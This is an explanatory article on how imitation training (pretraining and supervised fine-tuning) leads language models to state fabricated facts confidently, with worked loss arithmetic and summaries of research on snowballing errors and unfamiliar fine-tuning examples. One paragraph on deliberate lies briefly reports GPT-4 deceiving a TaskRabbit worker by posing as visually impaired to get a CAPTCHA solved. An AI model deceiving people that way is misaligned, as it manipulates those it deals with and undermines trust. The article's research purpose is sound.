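# Why training language models by imitation produces confident fabrication, and why generalisation makes it worse

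## What are imitation training and confident fabrication?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers train these models mostly by imitation, which means adjusting the model to assign higher probability to text somebody else wrote. The trained model writes fluently and reproduces many facts. It also makes specific, plausible and false statements about things it has no information on, such as a little-known person's birthday, in the same assured tone it uses to name the capital of France. Researchers usually call these statements "hallucinations", a word that also covers several other errors. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific false answer to a question whose answer the model never learned.

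Researchers disagree about how far imitation is to blame for fabrication. Following the disagreement takes some vocabulary, and a little arithmetic.

### Next-token prediction

Language models work with tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text, the software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

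Training uses text whose next token is already there to compare against. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. For an answer of several tokens y₁, y₂, … , y_T to a prompt x, the losses add up:

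L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_T | x, y₁, … , y_T₋₁)]

Suppose the prompt asks for a woman's birthday and the answer in the training data is "March 7". The model gives "March" a probability of 0.10 and then, after "March", gives "7" a probability of 0.04. The two losses are 2.30 and 3.22, for a total of 5.52. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to lower this total. If the probabilities rise to 0.20 and 0.10, the loss falls to 3.91, and the probability of "March 7" rises from 1 in 250 to 1 in 50. For scale, a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.37 on every token.

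*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the target in this calculation as a distribution with probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on every other token, so "8" and "banana" are equally wrong. Wrong tokens have no separate penalty; they lose probability only because the total has to stay at one, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out. The formula also has no term for whether the model could have worked out the date.

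### Three kinds of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as density estimation, in which the base model approximates the probability distribution that the documents came from. The base model is not yet much use for conversation. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) notes that a base model prompted with a question might continue with an answer, more questions, or a remark about how important the question is, since all of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

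Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows what the model imitates. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a demonstrated answer, and continue training the base model on the pairs. The model copies the answers of a demonstrator, who may be a human annotator or another language model. The loss is the one above, summed over the tokens of the answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls SFT "no different from pre-training", which is right about the objective, although the training text differs. In robotics, the same method is called behaviour cloning. Nobody can demonstrate an answer to every possible question, so developers rely on the model to generalise what it learned from the examples to other questions.

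Reinforcement learning starts from prompts without answers. The model generates an answer, and a scorer (a person, a program or another model) grades it or picks the best of several. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This is harder to run than SFT because the score usually comes only once, after the whole answer, and doesn't show which tokens deserved credit. Human scorers are also slow and expensive. Developers often apply reinforcement learning after SFT. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes this about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version in which people's judgements supply the score.

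Pretraining and SFT are both imitation training because they train the model to make text from an outside source more probable. Reinforcement learning lets the model give its own answer, such as "June 12", and find out that it was wrong, which SFT never does. Demonstrations can still be used in reinforcement learning. Goldberg suggests letting the model write its own response and having a second model grade it by comparing it with a human-written one, so the first model no longer has to reproduce the human answer word for word.

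### Four kinds of false output

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines "hallucination" as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated. This typical definition is too broad for a discussion of causes, because at least four different failures can produce a false sentence.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it fabricated the dates "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

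Factual forgetting happens when a model, after fine-tuning, gets a question wrong that it answered correctly before. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented city. A model taught that "Bergadena" is in Greece may start to place Milan in Greece as well. Kaplan and colleagues use the word "hallucination" only for this kind of error, so two papers with that word in their titles can be about quite different things.

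A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text. When GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was given a question about knuckle cracking, it answered that the habit may lead to arthritis, a claim that many people have made in writing. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of test questions built around popular misconceptions, calls such answers "imitative falsehoods", defined as false answers with high likelihood on the training distribution. The name can mislead, because a made-up birthday may well be a product of imitation too. It arises differently, though, since presumably no body of writing puts Kalai's birthday on 3 July.

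The remaining kind of false statement is the deliberate lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4. The model pretended to be visually impaired to try to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated programs out). It made the false statement for a purpose, not because it lacked knowledge.

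GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to a failure to generalise from the multiplication in its training data. The terminology is also unsettled. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "fabrication" for any active production of false content, including deliberate lies.

### Why "the model lies" is loose

In an essay retelling an argument from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, Goldberg writes that "supervised training teaches the model to lie". This is an inaccurate description of fabrication. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, under which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes the statement is false, and intends the other person to believe it. To lie about Kalai's birthday, a model would need some belief that the date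 it gives is wrong.

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but Ren and colleagues found a workable substitute. In their benchmark, they pressure a model to say something false, and separately ask it about the same matter three times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contrary statement under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, as with three different birthdays in three attempts, the benchmark records no belief and therefore no lie.

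"Bluffing" is a closer description. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who doesn't know the answer to a question in a written exam and puts down something plausible, with little confidence in it. But the student is aware that he is guessing, and whether a model has anything that works like this awareness is an empirical question.

### What "confident" means

In "confident fabrication", "confident" means that the model states its answer flatly, without "perhaps" or "I am not sure". This is different from the model assigning the answer a high probability. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) treat the probability of the answer token as the simplest measure of a model's certainty, and they separate certainty from knowledge. A model can give a wrong answer with high or low certainty, whether or not it has the right answer stored. They also warn that a model's own report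 of its certainty is often unreliable.

The birthday case shows that an answer can sound more certain than the model's probabilities justify. A bare "03-07" reads like a fact from a register, but a model that gives three different dates in three attempts is unlikely to have put most of its probability on any one of them. In a full sentence, a model may assign a very high probability to the words "birthday is" and then only a slightly higher probability to one date than to the others, yet the reader sees the whole sentence in the same tone.

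A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. These probabilities may be internal or stated in words, and a model can be well calibrated on the first and badly calibrated on the second. A calibrated model can also be entirely ignorant. If the answer is a day of the year and the model gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365, it is calibrated, because it is right about once in 365 times. But an answer sampled from that distribution is a definite date, stated without any sign of doubt, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Good internal calibration therefore does not by itself prevent confident fabrication.

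A model can avoid confident fabrication by abstaining, which means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to give a specific answer. Abstention is awkward to score because a model can always abstain without saying anything false. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful and accept that a model which says nothing else is perfectly truthful, so they also measure how informative the answers are. A useful model has to abstain on the questions it cannot answer and answer the others, so training or testing for this requires a way to tell which questions the model can answer.

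### Deciding whether a model knows a fact

Researchers cannot yet read a list of facts directly from a model, so they ask it the same question many times. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure for doing this with a base model. It uses ten different prompts for each question, each opening with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and their answers to show the model the format. For each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and 16 more with some randomness in the choice of tokens, for a total of 170 answers per question.

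A fact counts as known to the model if at least one of the 170 answers is correct, on the reasoning that the model must then have some association with the fact, and as unknown if none is. Gekhman and colleagues further divide known facts into three grades. The location of Benedict is unknown by this test, because their model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, among others, but never the correct Hubbard County. The capital of Toledo District is known, because the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda, though at other times it said Belmopan.

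The dividing line is a convention, and a generous one. When a question has only a dozen plausible answers, such as the month of somebody's birth, a model that is guessing could easily give the right one at least once in 160 random draws. Conversely, 170 failures make it likely that the model lacks the fact but don't prove it, since another phrasing might have produced the answer. Simhi and colleagues are stricter and count a fact as known only if the model answers correctly time after time. Gekhman and colleagues themselves call assessing a model's knowledge an open problem, because there is no independent record of what a model knows to check any method against. "Known" and "unknown" therefore describe how a model behaves under repeated questioning, and the labels can differ between two models trained on much the same text.

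Of the four kinds of false output, the repeated falsehood is the most clearly connected to imitation, because a model that repeats a common error has copied its sources successfully. A deliberate lie requires a further aim that the falsehood serves. It is harder to say how fabrication and factual forgetting relate to imitation. Both may arise when developers fine-tune a model on answers from a demonstrator who knows more than it does, and both can produce the same wrong answer, so the output alone doesn't show which one occurred. Which of these errors does imitation cause, and would another kind of training avoid them?

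## Why does imitating someone better informed teach a model to guess?

Imitation leads to fabrication most directly when the demonstrator knows something that the model does not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example in a 2023 talk, which the technology news site The Decoder reported. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact from pretraining, so the example only teaches it to answer from what it knows. Suppose the dataset also asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the pretraining text never gave it. The demonstrated answer, "Solo", is correct, but the model has no stored fact to produce it from. Training raises the probability of "Solo" anyway, and according to Schulman this teaches the model to make up answers.

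The demonstrator's answers depend on knowledge that the model lacks. The prompt contains only the question, so the model has no access to what the demonstrator remembered or looked up. The training loss falls whenever the model gives the demonstrated answer more probability, however the model arrives at it.

Developers could avoid the problem by training only on questions the model can answer, but Goldberg points out that they don't know which ones those are. Gekhman and colleagues later introduced a way to roughly estimate this by questioning the model repeatedly, though developers would have to redo it for each new model. Goldberg also limits the argument to questions that call for a true answer from the model's own knowledge. This excludes summarising a supplied text, since the model and the demonstrator read the same text, and writing a short story, which isn't expected to be true.

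The same reasoning applies to pretraining. The writer of an obituary knew when its subject was born, so a base model that learns to predict the obituary is imitating someone better informed.

One reader of Goldberg's note objected that if fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters, it will also store the new fact that the film is called "Solo". This is a fair point about that one film, but Goldberg considers memorising a single answer harmless and is concerned with what carries over to other questions. Another reader cited a chart in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, where models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than the base models did. This is consistent with the argument, because the base model was already an imitator of better-informed writers. The argument predicts fabrication wherever the demonstrator's knowledge exceeds the model's, but not which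 of two imitation-trained models will hallucinate more.

### Drawing the missing fact at random

A short piece of probability makes the argument exact. Let q be the question, a the answer, and h the hidden information, meaning whatever the demonstrator knows and the model does not. Then

P(a | q) = Σ_h P(a | q, h) P(h | q)

P(h | q) is the probability that the hidden information is h, given only the question q. P(a | q, h) is the probability that a demonstrator who knows h will give the answer a. The sum is over every possible h, a step statisticians call marginalising over h.

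Imitation training pushes the model towards P(a | q). Across questions the model can't distinguish, average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often demonstrators give each answer. Access to h would lower the loss further, but the model doesn't have it.

A language model samples its answer directly from this distribution. Another method is to draw a version of h at random from P(h | q) and then answer as a demonstrator would who had observed it. The chance of drawing a particular h and then a particular a is P(h | q) × P(a | q, h), and adding this up over h gives P(a | q), so both methods produce the same answers with the same frequencies. A model that copies a better-informed demonstrator therefore gives the same answers as somebody who invents the missing information and then speaks as if they had checked it, though the network need not carry out these two steps internally.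 *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) derives the same equivalence for programs that imitate an expert's actions and identifies it with Thompson sampling, a decision-making method in which the program draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts on it.

The formula also explains the confident tone. The demonstrator knows h, whatever its value, and states the answer without hedging. P(a | q, h) is therefore zero for every hedged answer under every value of h, so the sum over h is also zero. As a result, the model doesn't hedge even when it is uncertain which answer to give.

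Consider a question about a woman's birth year. All the demonstrators know the year and write it without qualification. The model gives 1931 a probability of 40 per cent, 1932 a probability of 25 per cent, and 35 other years 1 per cent each. Suppose these beliefs are calibrated. The chance that a sampled year is correct is the chance of drawing each year multiplied by the chance that it is the true one, added up over all the years:

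0.40² + 0.25² + 35 × 0.01² = 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0035 = 0.226

The model is right about 23 per cent of the time, but it would be right 40 per cent of the time if it always gave the most probable year. A comparison of three policies shows that the loss nevertheless favours sampling. The calculation treats each answer as a single token.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Average loss |
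|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a year from its beliefs | 23% | 77% | 0% | 2.32 |
| Puts 99% on 1931 and spreads 1% evenly over the other 36 years | 40% | 60% | 0% | 4.92 |
| Says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise draws a year from its beliefs | 11% | 39% | 50% | 3.02 |

The policy with the lowest loss makes the most false statements. Abstaining half the time halves the probability of every year, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss on each question, because no demonstrator ever wrote "I don't know" here. Concentrating on 1931 raises the loss even more, because the loss is very high whenever the true year is a different one. After training, developers can have the model pick the most probable year, which raises accuracy to 40 per cent, but the model still states that year as fact. "Probably 1931 or 1932" would be right 65 per cent of the time, but none of these demonstrators had any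 reason to write it.

Real demonstrators sometimes admit ignorance. If they say "I don't know" to 5 per cent of questions of this sort, the model learns to say it about 5 per cent of the time, even if it lacks the answer to 90 per cent of them. That rate reflects gaps in the demonstrators' knowledge, so the model will abstain on questions it can't answer only to the extent that its gaps coincide with theirs. They may partly coincide, since demonstrators and models both know less about obscure people than about famous ones.

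In principle, developers could close the gap by putting everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt. They can do this for a document the demonstrator consulted, but not for a lifetime of background knowledge. If they forget something, the model guesses in its usual tone, so its output doesn't reveal the omission.

### Demonstrators who know less, or calculate better

Demonstrators may also know less than the model. If the model has learned the birth year and they haven't, imitating them teaches it to say "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. The Decoder reports a related remark by Schulman that training on incorrect answers can cause a network to withhold information. Withholding an answer is usually less dangerous than fabricating one because it doesn't give the user a false date. But it leaves the model's knowledge unused and may lead developers to underestimate the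 model.

Both mismatches can occur in one model. If a chemist who doesn't follow football writes all the demonstrations, the model may learn to guess when asked about boiling points and to answer "I don't know" when asked about cup finals, whatever information it has about either.

The argument applies even when the demonstrator has no extra information. Suppose the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and has a calculator that takes a little effort to use. Asked for 1,241 times 123, the demonstrator writes 152,643 without using it. A model that copies this behaviour will also answer without the calculator, although it may be no better at multiplication than GPT-3, which gave 14,812. A demonstrator who is bad at arithmetic would teach the opposite habit, and the model would use the calculator even to multiply seven by eight. In both cases the model and the demonstrator see the same question,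 and the answer follows from it. The hidden h is now the result of a computation that only one of them can do, so giving the model every document the demonstrator ever read would not help.

### Copying a stronger model

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, which was cheaper than paying people to write demonstrations. Goldberg warned that this would cause both kinds of mismatch. Because the two models' knowledge differs, the small model would learn to make up answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer, and to abstain where ChatGPT had abstained, even if it could have answered correctly. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly expected that smaller models trained on ChatGPT's output, in the style of the early example Alpaca, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

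Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran a version of this experiment in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public examples of its answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style almost completely. GPT-4, acting as the judge, found an authoritative tone in 57 per cent of the outputs of LLaMA, one of the base models, in 98 or 99 per cent of the imitation models' outputs, and in 98 per cent of ChatGPT's.

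The imitation models did not acquire ChatGPT's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, accuracy fell from 17 to 10 per cent for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 20 to 15 per cent for the one with 13 billion. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked how one type of reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on an older one. The imitation model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong.

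This is good evidence that a model can copy a tone without the knowledge behind it, but weaker evidence that the models had learned to fabricate. The test gives no credit for a false answer or an abstention, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how many more false answers the models gave. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between the conversational style of the training data and the format of the test.

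Copying a better-informed model can produce more correct answers. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy rose to 22 per cent for the smaller model and 27 per cent for the larger. But a test that doesn't penalise errors rewards guessing, and the larger model still failed to give the right answer to 73 per cent of the questions. Practice with the format may also have helped the models retrieve facts they already had. Gudibande and colleagues lean towards this view of fine-tuning in general, so they suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models, since new knowledge in the demonstrations trains a model to guess.

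### After the first wrong word

Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so a guess affects everything that follows it. Schulman listed continuing an earlier mistake among the causes of hallucination, and Ortega and colleagues had already explained why a good imitator would be prone to it.

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The opened box always contains the prize in these records, so the model learns to predict the prize whenever a box is opened. This prediction is correct for the expert. If the model then has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box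 1 with probability one half. It conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true probability is still one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model takes its own action as evidence about the world. The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, which they write as do(a). An intervention is a choice made without access to the hidden fact, so it says nothing about that fact:

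P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The birth-year example works the same way. Before writing a year, the model gives a probability of 40 per cent to the woman having turned 14 in 1945. It then samples 1931 by chance. In the training text, people who wrote "She was born in 1931" knew that it was true, so once that sentence is in the context, the best prediction of the rest of the text puts the probability that she turned 14 in 1945 close to 100 per cent. The uncertainty about the year disappears from the model's probabilities, although the model has learned nothing about the woman.

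Later observations can correct the mistake, but slowly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The imitated expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the imitator starts by choosing machine 3 at random and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the belief rises to 33 per cent. Of the three 20-round sample runs that Ortega and colleagues show for this kind of imitator, two settled mainly on a wrong machine. In all three runs where the imitator treated its past choices as interventions, it ended up mostly on the right one.

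The analysis also applies to language models. Words that a user types are observations, and words that the model generates are interventions, but an ordinary language model conditions on both in the same way. In an imagined example, a fast-food assistant says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked the next question. According to the analysis, more data or a larger network doesn't remove this bias, because the demonstrations never show what the expert knew. The bias is small when the rest of the text makes the hidden information clear. The proposed method for training it away needs an expert who can say what they would have done in each situation the model gets into, which a fixed collection of demonstrations can't provide.

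These results describe an ideal predictor. A real network could learn to rely less on its own words, since chat data usually marks which passages come from the user and which from the assistant. But in supervised fine-tuning, the demonstrator wrote the assistant's passages, so the data encourages the model to rely on them.

### Tests on language models

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for errors that a model makes only because it has already committed to a wrong answer. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, United States senators and flight connections, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not reliably answer in a single step. Both models still began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, and then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 times 745,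 which is actually 9,685. When asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false justifications as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent.

Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain most of these false justifications. The recognition rates may somewhat overstate what the models know, since the right reply to a check on a false claim is always "No", and a model biased towards "No" would score well. The initial error resembles the mental-arithmetic case, where the model answers at once because people who have already worked out the answer usually state it first. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors, but when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95 per cent of the time.

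A cleaner test changes only the errors in the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no outside knowledge. They counted a turn as correct if the addition was right, even when the previous total was wrong. They then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was false. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as that share rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 had near-perfect accuracy after an error-free history, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. Their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

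Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most probable way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. This effect is broader than the one in the box example, where the model treats its error as true. Here the errors may simply be evidence that the writer is bad at addition. Both effects occur because the model conditions on its own output as if someone else had written it.

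The exceptions were Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, which kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue the context, or that the models may have done well because they worked out each turn without referring back to earlier answers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that inserting errors into models' reasoning reduced success rates by an average of 78 per cent in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42 per cent in larger ones, but caused no meaningful loss in DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model. Every model corrected itself at least some of the time, sometimes with a remark such as "Wait a minute".

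Later results suggest that this immunity is less general. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20 per cent. The new attempts repeated the structure of the old errors, and the effect persisted even when a model had correctly judged the earlier attempt wrong. A wrong solution contains more to copy than a wrong total, which may be why reasoning protected the Qwen3 models in the addition task.

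Wrong answers in the context also affect some models much more than others. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on the same problems with and without them. A high correlation means that a model still does best on the problems it did best on without the wrong answers. For Gemma2 9B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.30 after two wrong answers of its own and about zero after ten, when its original accuracy on a problem no longer predicted its new accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was still 0.73 after two.

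Unlike these experiments, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures invented facts in ordinary prose. Open models from three families wrote long factual answers, and a checking procedure compared each claim with the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Because some subjects are harder than others, Chakrabarti also checked that the pattern held within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. Neighbouring claims may still share a difficult subtopic, which would produce some clustering even if no error caused the next.

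The token probabilities fit Ortega and colleagues' account. A model's uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. The model's uncertainty had therefore subsided while its predictions still differed from the stronger model's. Chakrabarti then intervened at points of large disagreement, lowering the probability of tokens on which the two models differed unusually while holding their average disagreement fixed. At the most effective setting, the rest of the answer contained 35 to 74 per cent fewer unsupported claims. This supports a causal link, although the method needs a stronger model to identify the risky tokens.

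The figures support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable only in the sense that their error rate rises by a larger proportion over the course of an answer. On one of the benchmarks, about 11 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and roughly 28 per cent at the end, a rise of 153 per cent. The 0.6-billion model started at 63 per cent and finished at about 72. The larger model's proportional rise is greater because it makes so few errors at the start, and its answers are still much more accurate at the end.

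## Why does generalising from the demonstrations make the guessing worse?

Goldberg argues that a model trained on an answer it could not have known may either memorise that answer, which doesn't help it with anything else, or generalise the behaviour to new questions. The model had no stored title for the Han Solo film when it learned to answer "Solo", so if it generalises, it learns to give a plausible title whether or not it knows the real one.

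Developers want a model to generalise from its demonstrations, because one that only memorised them would be useless. But some demonstrations are unfamiliar, meaning their answers depend on something the base model doesn't know. The better the model generalises from these, the more readily it makes up answers elsewhere.

Examples whose facts the model already knows don't correct this, because two habits fit them equally well. One is to state the fact if the model can recall it and abstain otherwise. The other is to state whatever answer seems most plausible. A model that knows the capital of France says "Paris" under either habit. The habits lead to different responses only when the model lacks the fact. In those examples the demonstrator knows the fact and answers, so the training loss favours always answering.

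Some kinds of generalisation are useful. A commenter on Goldberg's note brought up arithmetic, which fine-tuning can apparently improve. A model that learns the rule for addition from examples will get new sums right, but there is no such rule for getting from a film's description to its title, or from a name to a birthday. From examples like these, the model can carry over only the kind of answer the demonstrator gave and how confidently they gave it.

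### Does training every parameter help?

The objection that full fine-tuning also stores the new fact depends on a contrast with lighter training. One commenter understood Schulman's talk to be about training that changes only the last layers of the network and leaves the stored knowledge unchanged. The commenter called full fine-tuning essentially pretraining and saw no reason it should teach a model to invent things. Another agreed, but asked why training only the last layers should leave the knowledge unchanged.

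Learning one film's title doesn't teach a model the titles of others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned to match biological terms with their code numbers. The test included 379 pairs that weren't in the training data and that the model had initially got wrong. After training, it got 5.8 per cent of them right.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to train all of a model's parameters on datasets that differ mainly in how much unfamiliar material they contain, then ask about subjects that appear in none of them. If the commenters are right, the unfamiliar material should do no harm. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Their training data were long human-written answers full of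 niche detail. To make a second version for comparison, they split the answers into separate claims, measured how uncertain the base model was about each, and removed the most uncertain quarter. They then asked the fine-tuned models for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 other subjects.

When Wu and colleagues trained models on the original answers, raising the share of the data used from 10 to 100 per cent lowered the proportion of correct claims from 57 to 50 per cent in the biographies and from 82 to 74 per cent in the descriptions. Updating every parameter did not prevent this decline. With the unfamiliar claims removed, more training data improved accuracy.

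The experiment isn't a perfect test. Removing the obscure claims also lowered the helpfulness ratings that an OpenAI model gave the answers, and a less detailed answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Three passes over the data may also be too few to store the new facts properly. Some of the errors could be factual forgetting, since Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with similar old ones. But the result is the opposite of what one would expect from the commenters' argument.

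### The blind guess

What exactly does a model learn from examples it has no knowledge to answer? Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a precise answer. Let s₁, s₂, … , s_N be the demonstrated answers in the N unfamiliar examples. The blind guess is the single distribution P that makes the total loss over these examples as small as possible:

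P_unf = the P that minimises L(P, s₁) + L(P, s₂) + … + L(P, s_N)

The guess is blind because P is the same for every question. According to the hypothesis, the model learns during fine-tuning to give the distribution P for unfamiliar examples, and later falls back on it whenever it meets an unfamiliar question. For familiar examples, pretraining has already built useful associations between question and answer, which fine-tuning can use. Unfamiliar examples largely lack these associations, so the right answer to each one is hard to find, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answers these examples have.

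In imitation training, if the answer y occurs n_y times among the N examples, the average loss is

−Σ_y (n_y / N) ln P(y)

which is smallest when P(y) = n_y / N. The blind guess simply reproduces the frequencies of the demonstrated answers.

Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar examples ask who did something, and the demonstrators give a name in 950 of them and say "I don't know" in 50. If p is the probability that the model gives a name, this choice contributes an average loss of

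−0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.95/p = 0.05/(1 − p), so p = 0.95, where the loss is 0.20. A model that answered with probability 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. One that abstained 95 per cent of the time, which would be sensible given how little information it has, would have a loss of 2.85. The model therefore learns to give a name 95 per cent of the time. It also picks names in proportion to their frequency, so if 19 of the 1,000 answers are "John Smith", it gives that answer to 1.9 per cent of unfamiliar questions.

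Adding familiar examples shouldn't change how often the model abstains on unfamiliar questions. Adding 9,000 of them, all with answers, would lower the share of "I don't know" in the whole dataset from 5 to 0.5 per cent, but the model should still abstain on 5 per cent of unfamiliar questions. Changing the answers in the 1,000 unfamiliar examples to "I don't know" should make it abstain on nearly all unfamiliar questions. This assumes that the model can internally distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

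Demonstrators who know more than the model teach it a distribution over the facts it lacks. A blind guess is the extreme case, in which the model uses nothing about the particular subject. By contrast, a model that gives 1931 a 40 per cent chance of being a woman's birth year is using something about her, perhaps when her name was popular. Most real questions offer at least a hint, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't describe these intermediate cases well.

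### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by altering the unfamiliar examples and keeping everything else about the training the same. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with options A to D, and short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. They counted a trivia question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than six of 12 sampled answers. This doesn't show complete ignorance, because the model could still have been right up to five times.

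In one MMLU experiment, the demonstrated answers were spread evenly over the four letters in both the familiar and the unfamiliar examples. On familiar test questions, the fine-tuned model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved towards 25 per cent for each letter. In another experiment, the familiar examples were unchanged, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. The model still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it moved towards 50 per cent B and 50 per cent C, even when the right answer was A or D. Nothing in those questions suggested B or C; the model had learned the preference from other questions it couldn't answer.

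The trivia experiments compared three ways of labelling the same questions. When every training example had its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know" instead, the model abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. A third model, the control, was trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but Kang and colleagues assigned them at random to familiar and unfamiliar questions. How often this model abstained didn't depend on whether the question was familiar.

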